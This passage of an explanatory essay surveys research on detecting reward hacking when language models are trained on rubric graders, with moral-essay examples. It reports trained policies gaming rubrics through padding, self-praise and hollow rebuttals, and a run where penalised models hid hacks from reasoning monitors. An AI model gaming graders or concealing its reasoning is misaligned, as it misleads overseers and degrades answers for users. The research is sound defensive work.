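| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

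This test was not quite "rubric-free," because the graders' instructions listed the first five dimensions, emphasized factual correctness, and ranked a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. Those instructions penalized the habit that the rubric had encouraged.

The fall in factual correctness seems to be largely a result of longer answers. The scale counted errors, with 7 for none, 5 for one or two, and 1 for five or more. Answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800 during training, so a policy that made mistakes at a constant rate would have lost points just by writing more. As answers to a given prompt met more of the rubric, the share of claims that were false hardly changed, but the number of false claims tended to rise, which is still worse for patients.

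Part of the damage came from grader errors, since a stronger training grader reduced the loss in both medicine and science, though it didn't remove it. In medicine, the overall rating fell by about 2.3 points with the weak grader and about 1 point with the strong one. In science, it fell by about 1.7 points with the weak grader and about 0.3 points with the strong one.

### Rewards for including something

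Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model sort 12,956 rubric criteria by what each one checks. *Presence* criteria reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting. *Absence* criteria require it to be free of something, such as false statements or invented details. Presence criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence criteria 8.6%.

During training, the policy's score on presence criteria rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its score on absence criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was on safety disclaimers, which are among the easiest things for a policy to add to a medical answer.

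The imbalance is hard to avoid because an expert can list the dozen things a good answer should mention, but nobody can list every way an answer might mislead or wander. Training on such a list therefore rewards a policy for adding material and does little to discourage it from including too much.

The reversal was weaker on HealthBench, where physicians wrote the criteria and absence criteria carry 22.5% of the weight. Excluding ties, graders with the rubric preferred the trained policy on 68% of prompts, and graders without it preferred the untrained policy on 57%. This fits the explanation, but the reversal could also be weaker because HealthBench has different questions or because the policy never trained on its criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational and suggest reweighting the criteria or adding penalties as the next experiment.

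### Criteria kept out of training

Held-out criteria specify in advance what the grader should look for, whereas an overall verdict leaves that to the grader. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used two sets of HealthBench criteria to score a Qwen3-4B policy trained on medical rubrics. The first set is specific to each question and resembles the training rubrics. The policy's score on it, which the paper calls coverage, rose from 26.6 to 32.1 during training. The second set contains criteria chosen by physician consensus, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. The score on that set fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

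DeepSeek-V4-Pro did the scoring in both cases, so the opposite movements come from the criteria. It is a reasonable but imperfect stand-in for a physician on the consensus criteria, where its agreement with physicians' marks was 0.62, compared with 0.65 for the average physician.

One user in the test wrote only "My baby has a fever." The trained policy replied with 10,890 characters and failed both applicable consensus criteria. One of them is that an emergency referral should not be so wordy or indirect that it distracts the user from seeking care.

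### How easy criteria pay for a decisive one

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes much of the problem to the weighted sum. The two essays below, both on the care-home promise, are scored on five invented criteria.

| Criterion | Weight | Group | Short essay | Long essay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States what the promise asks of her | 2 | Conflict | met | met |
| States what his safety asks of her | 2 | Conflict | met | met |
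| Explains which duty gives way, and why | 3 | Conflict | met | not met |
| Describes alternatives to a care home | 2 | Practical help | not met | met |
| Suggests how to tell him | 2 | Practical help | not met | met |

Under a weighted sum, the short essay earns 7 of 11 points (64%) and the long essay earns 8 (73%). The long essay wins even though it doesn't resolve the conflict the daughter wrote in about.

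Now suppose that a group earns its combined weight only if all its criteria hold. Write W for the weight of group k, and let g be 1 if a criterion is met and 0 if not. Then

$$R = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in k} g_i}{\sum_k W_k}$$

The short essay still earns the 7 points for the first group. The long essay fails that group and keeps only the 4 points for practical help, so its score drops to 36%.

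Grouping also rewards the policy most for improving on the piece it usually misses, whereas a sum gives a fixed number of points for meeting a criterion, however hard it is to meet. Suppose the policy states each duty in 90% of its essays but explains which one gives way in only 20%, and that these are independent. If it learns to give that explanation in 30% of essays, its average score rises by 2.7 points under the sum and by 5.2 under grouping. If it instead learns to state the promise's demands every time, the average rises by 1.8 points under the sum and by 1.1 under grouping.

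The paper tested this by training policies on the same medical criteria, turned into a reward in different ways.

| Reward | Consensus criteria | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria tripled | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Groups that must all hold | 34.9 | 33.8 |
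| One overall score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Grouping the criteria into all-or-nothing sets recovered about a third of the loss. So did a simpler change, in which the grader read the whole list and gave one score from 1 to 10. The loss therefore seems to come from scoring each criterion separately. Tripling the weight of the critical criteria and removing the weight from duplicate and formatting criteria recovered none of it. Answers from training under the shorter length limit were 42% shorter but hardly better, so length alone does not explain the loss.

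No version came near the untrained policy's 54.1. Points still add up across groups, so a policy can gain some by padding its answers, and the grouped policy's answers were still more than three times as long as the untrained policy's.

Grouping causes a problem in ethics that it does not cause in medicine. A utilitarian might hold that the promise matters only for its effects, and so not discuss what she owes simply because she promised. This essay loses 2 of the 11 points under the sum but 7 under grouping, even if its explanation of what she should do is excellent. Whoever forms the groups decides which omissions are disqualifying, and competent philosophers will disagree about that.

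Grouping takes almost no extra work as a diagnostic, though, because a developer who has stored the mark for every criterion can recompute old scores under several groupings without regrading anything. If the sum rises between two checkpoints while the scores under most reasonable groupings fall, gains on easy criteria are outweighing losses on hard ones.

### Where overall verdicts conflict

The same paper contains contrary results for separate policies trained on weighted sums in medicine, science, dialogue and writing. Two graders from different model families, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna, compared answers from the trained and untrained policies without seeing any rubric. The table gives the share of decided pairs in which each grader preferred the *untrained* policy.

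| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

Only medicine shows a clear reversal. In writing, both graders almost always preferred the trained policy, and its score on four general criteria, such as adapting to the user and avoiding repetition, rose by 16 points. Both graders also preferred the trained policy in dialogue, though GPT-5.6-luna did so only narrowly. Evidently, training on a weighted sum of mostly presence criteria does not always make answers worse. The paper does not establish why writing improved.

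The split in science is the most instructive result for ethics. It is a little less extreme than the percentages make it look, because they leave out ties and pairs where the verdict changed when the answers swapped places. GPT-5.6-luna reached a stable decision on 166 of the 300 science pairs, so it chose the untrained policy in about half of all 300. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the trained policy in 262.

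DeepSeek-V4-Pro's scores on separate criteria also conflicted with its overall rankings. When it marked the same science answers on the four general criteria one at a time, the trained policy scored 12 to 13 points lower than the untrained one. Among the trained answers it had ranked higher overall, at most 1% passed the criterion against redundant material, compared with 35% to 42% of the untrained answers. But the trained answers were more complete, with coverage up from 51.8 to 62.9 on a test of research questions. That completeness outweighed the extra length in DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rankings of whole answers, but not in GPT-5.6-luna's.

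Neither grader has made an obvious mistake. Someone who wants a survey of the research should probably side with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and someone who wants a direct answer with GPT-5.6-luna. Readers can disagree about moral essays in the same way, because some want every consideration covered and others want an argument that reaches a conclusion. A developer who asked only one of these models for an overall verdict would have been confident in a conclusion that depended on which model they happened to choose.

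### How MoReBench builds and checks its rubrics

The criteria in *MoReBench* were prepared more carefully than those in most training rubrics. The experts were asked to write criteria that each tested one thing and that most good responses would meet, whatever their line of argument. A second expert then reviewed each rubric, split compound criteria, merged duplicates, and removed any criterion that assumed a moral claim many philosophers reject. The research team checked the result.

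The benchmark's designers also tested the grader. Pairs of experts marked three models' answers to 100 of the dilemmas, with good agreement (a kappa of 0.75, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). The chosen grader, GPT-oss-120b, reached a macro-F1 of 76.3 against those marks in its worst category, close to the best model's 77.5. Experts also wrote essays of low, medium and high quality for 30 dilemmas, and the three levels received significantly different scores.

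That last check protects against gaming less than it appears to. The instructions for a low-quality essay asked for the work of an average middle schooler, who decides quickly and overlooks most of the people affected. A rubric full of criteria that check whether something is mentioned will catch that. But a trained policy is more likely to mention everyone affected without weighing any of the considerations, and none of the three quality levels resembles such an essay.

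The rubrics do tend to give credit for what an essay includes. Fewer than 9% of the criteria have negative weights, and together they account for about 10% of the total weight. Some criteria with positive weights also give credit for avoiding something, so the comparison with medicine is rough.

One published rubric scores essays about a Himalayan expedition leader who must choose between turning back and pressing on for irreplaceable medical data after a climber shows early signs of altitude sickness. The rubric has 20 criteria worth 51 points, counting the penalties an essay avoids. An essay earns 3 points for noting that the team's physiologist wants to continue, as many as it earns for explaining how its conclusion follows from the analysis. An essay that met every other criterion but neither weighed the competing values nor justified its conclusion would lose 6 points and score 88%.

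A developer can search for such gaps before training. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write answers that met every criterion in a rubric but contained a serious defect. The same model, acting separately as judge, confirmed the defect. They then revised the rubric until it caught the defect, and repeated the process. Rubrics built this way picked the better of two answers 77% of the time, against 70% for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt. For moral essays, philosophers would have to confirm the defects, which is manageable if the defect is as plain as a missing justification.

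### Rescoring the same moral answers

Changing the criteria can also shift scores substantially, even without any training. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that many of *MoReBench*'s criteria break its own rule that they should be general. They had GPT-5.4 check all 11,450 criteria for the 500 public dilemmas and rewrite those that only one line of argument would meet. Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the rewrites, and 44% of the criteria changed.

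The researchers then rescored 13 models' existing answers with the original grader. The average score rose from 70.9 to 89.3, and every model gained between 16.8 and 20.8 points. The gap between the best and worst models shrank from 11.7 points to 7.6. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, scored 89.0, level with much larger ones.

In one dilemma, a user hesitates to take medication that a therapist recommends. An original criterion required the answer to explain that refusing would leave the therapist without a clear path forward. The rewritten version requires the answer to address the practical implications of refusing, including the effect on treatment options. The complaint about the original is fair, because many good answers would not mention the therapist's predicament.

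But the new version is also easier to satisfy with a passing remark, and another of Zhu and Lazar's tests suggests that this affects scores. They found 5,181 cases in which a criterion written by a philosopher and one written by a model made much the same point, and had a grader mark the same answer on both. Answers met the philosophers' criteria 81.4% of the time and the models' criteria 89.4%. In one pair, about a research leader deciding whether to retract a paper, the philosopher's criterion requires an answer to give the possible legal consequences and explain how they affect the reasoning, while the model's requires only an acknowledgment of the legal risks. An answer by DeepSeek V3.2 failed the first and passed the second.

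Such extra demands seem useful for detecting gaming, though Zhu and Lazar see them as a flaw because each criterion should test one thing. A hollow essay mentions a consideration without connecting it to the conclusion, and a criterion that tests only for the consideration can't detect that. The higher scores may be a fairer estimate of what the models know, but the rewritten rubric may still be worse to train against. It also leaves less room for scores to rise, so real improvements would be harder to see.

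When Zhu and Lazar asked models to write rubrics for 100 dilemmas instead of answering them, the rubrics captured 81% to 89% of what the philosophers' rubrics contained. LLaMA 3.1 8B's rubrics captured 86.2%, although its ordinary answers scored only 53.5 on the philosophers' criteria. Even a small model can apparently predict most of what the experts will look for. A policy trained on these rubrics could therefore gain many points by listing considerations it can already generate, without getting any better at weighing them. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that the current rubric method cannot test whether a recommendation coheres with the reasoning behind it.

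The philosophers' rubrics also have gaps. In the 100 dilemmas where these rubrics seemed to have the most to add, 11 models' rubrics contained 5,748 points that the philosophers' lacked, while the philosophers' contained 2,542 that the models' lacked. The exact ratio is somewhat suspect because GPT-5.4 helped decide which points counted as unique, and its own rubrics came out best. Many of the models' extra points are also general advice about reasoning, which Zhu and Lazar concede may not count as moral considerations.

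### What a reversal shows

Suppose the care-home essays' rubric scores rise from 60 to 85 during training, but the same graders prefer the pre-training essays when judging without the rubric. By itself, this reversal shows only that whatever changed in the essays is weighted differently in the rubric than in the graders' overall judgment. The rubric may omit something important, or the graders may prefer short essays when they have no rubric.

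To decide between these, the developer has to find out what the later essays lost and ask the rubric's authors whether that loss matters to them. If the essays contain more false claims about dementia, nearly any rubric author would say the rubric should have penalized them, so the score rose partly because of a gap in the rubric. If the essays have only become longer, some rubric authors would still consider the score correct. If the developer can't identify anything the essays lost, the reversal is weak evidence of gaming.

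Overall verdicts are riskier in ethics because a grader may prefer the essay whose conclusion it shares. *MoReBench*'s rubrics gave nearly equal scores to strong essays on opposite sides, but a grader without a rubric lacks that protection. Before relying on such graders, a developer could test whether they favor one side when given pairs of strong essays that reach opposite conclusions. The developer could also compare early and late essays only where both recommend the same thing.

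Held-out criteria avoid some of this if they test something the training criteria do not. *MoReBench* labels each criterion by purpose, so a developer could train on the criteria for identifying considerations and hold out those for integrating them logically, which make up about 24% of the total. If the training score rises while the held-out score falls, the policy is identifying considerations at the expense of weighing them. Philosophers who disagree about the daughter's promise could still agree that this is a loss.

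## Traces of gaming in the text and in the model

A second score is only as reliable as the grader that gives it, and nobody has calibrated a grader for moral essays. A developer can find some evidence of gaming without a second score by looking for new habits in the essays, editing essays to see which changes the training grader rewards, and examining the training log and the policy's probabilities.

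### New habits in the essays

Policies often pick up habits as they learn what a grader rewards. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the trained medical policy's answers were about four times as long as the untrained policy's. In one emergency case, the trained policy didn't advise calling 911 until 2,165 characters into its answer. In moral essays, a developer might look for a fixed template, praise for the essay's own fairness, the same objection in every essay, or less variety overall.

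Such a habit is evidence of gaming only if the grader rewards it and a good essay doesn't need it. A habit the grader doesn't reward can't explain a rising score and is probably a side effect of training, while one that good essays need would also appear if the policy's essays were actually getting better.

| Habit | Why a grader might reward it | Do good essays need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Greater length | More chances to meet criteria | Sometimes, if the dilemma is complicated |
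| The same headings every time | Material is easier to match to criteria | No, but headings can help readers |
| Praise for its own balance | The grader takes the claim as proof | No |
| The same objection every time | The criterion asks only for an objection | Rarely, since objections depend on the case |
| Firmer conclusions | A criterion asks for a concrete recommendation | Philosophers disagree |

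How strongly a writing habit suggests gaming depends on how much more common it is in gamed runs than in honest ones. Suppose a developer thinks gaming and improvement are equally likely. If fixed headings spread in 90% of gamed runs and 70% of honest ones, seeing them raises the probability of gaming only from 50% to 56%. If self-praise spreads in 30% of gamed runs and 1% of honest ones, seeing it raises the probability from 50% to 97%. Not seeing self-praise lowers the probability only from 50% to 41%, because most gamed runs in this example don't have it either.

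Falling variety is weak evidence of overoptimization on its own. A developer could measure it by having the policy write ten essays on the care-home promise at each checkpoint and counting the different objections they raise. A fall from seven objections to two would be a clear change, but reinforcement learning tends to reduce variety even with a perfect grader, because it makes high-scoring essays more likely and all others less likely. If the two remaining objections are the strongest, the essays have probably improved.

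Length is also ambiguous, although there is some evidence about why it grows. Mahmoud and colleagues found that answers meeting more of the presence criteria, which reward an answer for containing something, tended to be longer and to make more factual claims, but they found no such association for absence criteria. This suggests that the rubric rewarded the material that made the answers long. Testing whether the grader would have scored a shorter version of the same answer differently requires changing the answer, because a correlation can't show this.

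### Editing answers to see what earns points

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* includes a test of this kind. Before training, the researchers edited the policy's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how each edit changed the reward. They tested the weighted sum, the all-or-nothing groups, and a third reward that rewrote each group as a short description with a *failure clause*, a condition such as delaying urgent care that forfeits the group's credit.

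| Edit | Weighted sum | All-or-nothing groups | Groups with failure clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a specific item without analyzing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase the answer | about +1 | about +1 | about +1 |

The paraphrase shows roughly how much scores move when the meaning stays the same. Under the weighted sum, naming an item raised the score about seven times as much as paraphrasing did, while deleting the key advice lowered it by no more than paraphrasing raised it. If these effects add up, an answer that drops its main recommendation and names one more item would score about 6 points higher. Naming only the topic also added text but didn't raise the score, so the extra text itself doesn't explain the gain.

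Deleting the key advice lowered the score only slightly, and this result is harder to interpret. The rubric may give the advice too little weight, or the untrained policy's answers may have earned few points for it in the first place, since they met few of the criteria. A cleaner test would delete only advice that the grader had already credited.

These edits predict some of the damage that training later does. The researchers repeated the naming edit in three other subjects and also tried adding correct, relevant material that no criterion required. The last column of this table shows how much each trained policy's score changed on criteria kept out of training.

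| Subject | Points gained by adding unrequested substance | Naming gain as a share of that | Change on held-out criteria after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 22.7 | 32% | −28.9 |
| Science | 10.8 | −8% | −11.2 |
| Dialogue | 17.9 | 13% | −7.1 |
| Writing | 18.9 | 7% | +16.0 |

Medicine, where empty naming earned the most reward, had the largest drop in held-out score. Science breaks the pattern, since naming earned nothing there and the held-out score still fell by more than in dialogue. Its criteria require things like a derivation of a threshold energy, which a policy can't satisfy by mentioning it, and 195 of the 300 naming edits left the science reward unchanged. The paper attributes the drop in science to real but unrequested material. Writing is a more worrying exception for anyone using the test as an alarm, because its reward for unrequested material was the second highest,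 yet the trained policy improved. The paper suggests this may be because policies trained on writing work added material into the text instead of appending it.

### The matching test for a moral argument

The same edits are easy to design for ethics. For example, an essay might argue that the daughter may move her father because he asked for the promise in order to be safe, and he is no longer safe at home.

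| Edit | Example | What a sound grader should do |
|---|---|---|
| Add an unexamined objection | "Some will object that a promise is a promise." | Add few points or none |
| Mention objections in general | "There are also objections to consider." | Add nothing |
| Add an objection with a reply | "He relied on her word. But he relied on it for his safety, which she can no longer provide." | Add a clear gain |
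| Remove the decisive premise | Delete every statement that he asked for the promise in order to be safe | Deduct clearly |
| Paraphrase | The same argument in other words | Leave the score almost unchanged |

The most useful comparison is between the score gains from an unexamined objection and an answered one. A small gain for the unexamined objection may be fair, because some philosophers think an honest essay should admit to an objection even when it has no reply. But if the unexamined objection raises the score nearly as much as the answered one, training will do little to teach the policy to write replies.

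Removing the decisive premise takes more care. The editor only needs to find the premise on which the essay's conclusion depends. A Kantian and a utilitarian can both do this, even if they reject the argument or disagree about which premise *ought* to decide the case. The editor should choose essays with a single line of argument, since an essay with two independent arguments may deserve most of its score after losing one. The prose should also read smoothly after the deletion, or the grader may be reacting to a gap in the text rather than to the missing premise.

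The test doesn't need many essays. If the score changes caused by an edit have a standard deviation of 10 points, their average over 100 essays has a standard error of 1 point, which is small enough to detect an effect like the 7.3 points in medicine. Two editors from different traditions could prepare 100 essays in a few days.

An editing test measures a flaw in the grader but doesn't show whether the policy has exploited it, so the test needs to be combined with a count of how often the habit appears before and after training. Suppose deleting the hollow rebuttal from later essays lowers their scores by 12 points on average, and hollow rebuttals appear in 10% of essays before training and 80% after. The habit then accounts for about 0.7 × 12 = 8.4 points of the rise from 60 to 85. This estimate assumes that the hollow rebuttals didn't replace real ones, which would have earned the points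 anyway.

The evidence for stress tests as a general-purpose detector is weak. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) reports 78.4% precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and 81.7% recall (the share of gaming caught) in reinforcement learning. The current version dates from January 2026. The original, posted in July 2025 as *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, contains no stress test but reports the same precision and recall for a combination of six other detectors. Two different methods are unlikely to produce identical figures, so these shouldn't count as evidence for the stress test unless the researchers explain how the methods are related.

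The original experiments also used tasks far from moral argument, such as Atari games and simulated robots, and experts labeled 2,156 episodes as gamed or not. Two of the six detectors compare the proxy reward with the true objective, which a developer scoring moral essays can't do.

### Finding the onset in a training log

Editing tests only check for flaws that somebody has thought of. Wang and colleagues built an agent that looks for unknown flaws by reading the training log. They tested it on their six gamed runs in CHERRL, where they had planted the flaw themselves and knew when the gaming began.

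The agent is a language model with tools for reading the log, searching for patterns and running calculations. It has access to the training step, the prompt, the rubric, the policy's answer and the overall score, but not the clean score or the bonus. It compares early answers with late ones, proposes a shortcut that might explain the difference, and measures how often the shortcut occurs. It then narrows down the step when the shortcut began to spread and checks a sample of high-scoring answers. If no proposed shortcut passes these checks, it raises no alarm.

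Wang and colleagues compared this agent with Claude Code, a general coding agent, and with two chain-of-thought monitors that judge each training step in isolation. The table shows how many steps early (−) or late (+) each one placed the onset.

| Run | Onset | Log-reading agent | Claude Code with Opus | Chain-of-thought monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | +4 | −8 | −146 |
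| VerInstruct, favored words | 116 | +16 | +35 | +53 |
| VerInstruct, three-part format | 301 | +82 | −180 | −18 |
| HealthBench, favored words | 91 | −5 | +19 | missed |
| HealthBench, closing tone | 68 | +7 | +22 | missed |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | −6 | −10 | missed |

The agent's errors total 120 steps with its best underlying model and 167 with another. Claude Code's errors total between 198 and 420 steps, depending on the underlying model, but it found gaming in every run. The monitors missed all three medical runs, and letting one of them see the score didn't help. A reassuring closing or a word like "empower" looks normal in a single medical answer and becomes suspicious only when it spreads from a few answers to most of them.

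The agent's largest error, on the three-part format, is less serious than it looks, because its estimate of step 383 falls within the range of onsets that different thresholds gave. Because the onsets vary with the threshold, an error of 4 steps doesn't show that the agent's estimates are precise to 4 steps.

These runs were also easier than a real one because each contained a single planted flaw with a large bonus. All six contained gaming, so measuring how often the agent raises a false alarm requires runs without it, such as the two CHERRL settings in which the policy never found the bonus.

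An agent of this kind could probably report that rebuttals had spread from, say, 20% of moral essays to 90%. It would then have to judge whether those rebuttals are real, and as a language model it has much the same weaknesses as the graders. A developer could use the agent to find what changed and when, and let people judge whether the change is good.

Developers should also save early checkpoints. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* retrained its medical policies and tested them every 50 steps, the score on physicians' consensus criteria fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps and then to 23.8 by the end. More than half of the drop came before the first saved checkpoint, so a developer who compared only later checkpoints would have missed most of it.

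### The self-internalization gap

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a measure that uses no grader. It compares how the policy writes with and without the rubric in its instructions. At each checkpoint, they had the policy write ten answers to each of 300 prompts with the rubric included, then calculated the probability the policy assigned to those same answers with and without the rubric.

Write ℓ for the average log-probability per token of an answer, where a token is a word or part of a word. With N prompts and K answers to each, the *self-internalization gap* at checkpoint t is

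$$\Delta(t) = \frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\left[\,\ell^{\text{without rubric}}(o_{ij}) - \ell^{\text{with rubric}}(o_{ij})\,\right]$$

where o is an answer that the policy wrote while seeing the rubric. Such answers are usually more probable with the rubric than without it, so the gap is normally negative. It approaches zero as the policy learns to write, without seeing the rubric, what it would have written with it.

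Suppose essays on the care-home promise have an average log-probability of −0.60 per token with the rubric and −0.75 without it. The gap is −0.15, so hiding the rubric makes each token about 14% less probable on average. If the average without the rubric rises to −0.66 during training, the gap shrinks to −0.06, or about 6% per token.

In all four of the study's main runs, the gap correlated strongly with the reference panel's score (0.91 to 0.97). These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because any two curves that rise quickly and then level off will correlate highly. The timing of the peaks is better evidence. With the weak training grader, the gap came closest to zero in the middle of training, within 100 steps of the panel's peak, while the training grader's own score peaked at or near the end. The same pattern appeared with larger policies. With the strong grader, all three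 measures peaked near the end, so their agreement is little evidence. Mahmoud and colleagues also checked that response length didn't explain the result, but they had only one training run per setting.

The gap tracks the panel's score because both depend on the rubric. The score measures how well answers meet the rubric, and the gap measures how closely the policy's ordinary answers resemble the ones it writes when shown the rubric. Neither measures anything the rubric leaves out. In the medical run with the strong grader, the gap kept closing until the last checkpoint, so a developer who used it to decide when to stop would have trained to the end. Yet when the panel's models judged without the rubric, they usually preferred the untrained policy's answers.

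In ethics, gaming could even narrow the gap. If the rubric requires an essay to address an objection, a policy shown the rubric may well write a hollow rebuttal. As training teaches the policy to write hollow rebuttals without the rubric too, the gap will close. A developer should therefore read some of the essays written with the rubric. If they are no better than the policy's ordinary essays, the narrowing gap is not evidence of progress.

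### What happens when a trace is penalized

Penalizing a trace of gaming can remove the trace without stopping the gaming. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives the details. The run was small, and no production model came from it.

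Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often hacking-related terms appeared in the reasoning, fell by 61% during training. But solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the process that applied the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning, open discussion stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop.

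If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, there were roughly 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent hacks would have risen from 11 to 46, and openly discussed ones would have fallen from 89 to 80. Someone who monitored only the terms would have seen a 61% improvement while the total number of hacks was growing.

A policy that reasons before writing a moral essay might write in its reasoning that the grader will probably reward an objection, so it will add one. That sentence is better evidence of gaming than almost anything in the essay, and penalizing it would mostly train the policy to leave it out. Its absence doesn't prove that the policy isn't gaming the grader, particularly if the policy can control what it writes in its reasoning. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro turned out to be very good at controlling its reasoning, but nobody knew this when it was released because the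 benchmark for that ability didn't exist yet.

Penalizing a habit in the essays themselves is different, because the habit may itself be a fault. Readers gain nothing from an essay's praise for its own fairness, so removing it is a small improvement. But the developer can then no longer treat its absence as a good sign, and the policy may find another way to earn the points. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, for example, a shorter length limit hardly improved the medical answers. A developer who penalizes some habits should keep others out of the reward, so that they can still serve as warnings.

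### When the trace is a real improvement

In ethical argumentation, clearer structure and firmer conclusions are the features most likely to be mistaken for gaming. They would stand out in a training log and may raise the score, but they can also make an essay better. For example, a reader who has to decide this month how to care for her father may be better served by an essay that separates what she owes him from what she can physically do, and then recommends something.

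As a safeguard, the developer can train another policy from the same starting point with a stronger grader and look for the same habits. If headings spread in both runs, they probably don't come from the weak grader's particular errors, though they could come from a flaw that both graders share. If stock objections spread to 80% of essays with the weak grader and to 25% with the strong one, the weak grader is probably rewarding something that the strong one doesn't.

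Another test is to change the facts of the dilemma. Suppose the father has fallen once in two years, his daughter is healthy, and he still says clearly that he wants to stay at home. Even if a care home was the right recommendation in the original case, the new essay should be less confident or recommend something else. If the policy makes the same recommendation with the same confidence, that confidence does not depend on the facts, whatever score the grader gives. Philosophers who disagree about the original case could still agree that these facts matter.

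The developer can test objections in a similar way by taking the objection paragraph from the care-home essay, changing the names, and putting it into an essay about a promise to repay a friend. If it fits just as well there, the policy didn't base it on the details of the father's case.

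## Blind re-rating by human experts

Several of the checks above end with someone reading an essay and judging, for example, whether a rebuttal is real. A developer can get that judgment more directly by having experts rate essays from before and after training without knowing which is which. This *blind re-rating* replaces the errors of language-model graders with human errors, so it helps to know how well experts agree about arguments that no policy has been trained to write.

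### How far experts agree

Three annotators scored debate-website arguments for Wachsmuth and colleagues, producing the *Dagstuhl-15512-ArgQuality* collection (2017). They agreed only moderately, even though they were experts and, according to *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?* (2024), had guidelines that defined every dimension.

Averaging over more raters helps when their errors are random. If any two raters' scores correlate at r, then the average of k raters correlates with the average of another k similar raters at

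$$\frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

With r = 0.5, the formula gives 0.75 for three raters and 0.91 for ten. Ten raters are affordable if they needn't be experts. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) lists a later version of the same collection in which 108 undergraduates rated the texts, with up to ten rating each argument. But the formula measures only how consistent the averages are, so a high value could just mean that the novices agree about which text sounds most convincing.

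The critiques that Cooper and colleagues collected are closer to moral essays. Normative ethics is only one of their topics, and the paper doesn't say what share of the critiques it accounts for, so the agreement figures describe philosophical argument in general. Raters gave each critique seven scores from 0 to 1.

| Dimension | What the rater asks |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How much would the position suffer if the claims under attack were false? |
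| Strength | How far does the critique refute those claims? |
| Correctness | What proportion of the critique is true? |
| Clarity | Can a careful reader pin down what it means? |
| Dead weight | How much of it neither argues nor clarifies anything? |
| Single issue | Does it stick to one point? |
| Overall | How good is it, all things considered? |

Under the instructions, a critique whose only objection is that the position doesn't justify its claims should generally score zero for strength, and an appeal to what most philosophers think gets no credit. Raters didn't see who or what had written a critique, and rating a short one took them about 5 to 15 minutes.

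To measure agreement, four people rated the same 52 critiques, and two others rated some of them. They worked separately and then spent seven or eight hours discussing their differences, with instructions not to change a rating just because others disagreed. Cooper and colleagues measured disagreement as a weighted average of the score differences, with half the weight on the overall score. The raters' scores were on average 0.08 to 0.13 away from the group's final average before discussion, and 0.06 to 0.07 away afterwards. The scores from GPT-5, the best model at the time, were 0.17 away.

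This comparison slightly favors the human raters, because the average includes each rater's own final score but not GPT-5's. A fairer comparison uses the 209 critiques that both Caspar Oesterheld and Emery Cooper rated. Oesterheld's scores differed from Cooper's first scores by 0.139 on average, and GPT-5's differed from hers by 0.208. Experts who work together seem to share a standard that the model had only partly learned, though people from another school of philosophy might not share it.

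Most of the large disagreements arose because raters read a text differently or expected different amounts of detail. In one case, the raters came to largely agree on a critique's strength even though they disagreed about whether its conclusion was true, which is mildly encouraging for ethics. Three large disagreements remained after the discussion, and two of them show what could go wrong when experts rate moral essays.

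One critique attacked the view that only active interference by other people can limit freedom, so poverty doesn't. It compared a person born without legs to a person whose government had removed theirs at birth, and argued that it would be odd to call only the second unfree to walk. Four raters gave it overall scores of 0.35, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78, because they differed on how compelling the comparison was. The other critique attacked a proposal to make every district match the country's ethnic proportions, by relocating households if necessary. It objected that people have a right to choose where they live, and added little else. Its overall scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.70. Some raters thought anyone making the proposal would already have taken this objection into account, while others gave credit for raising it.

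The second critique resembles the bare objection that a promise is a promise. Experts would probably disagree about how much credit such a critique deserves, so a developer can't assume that they will settle every case where graders disagree.

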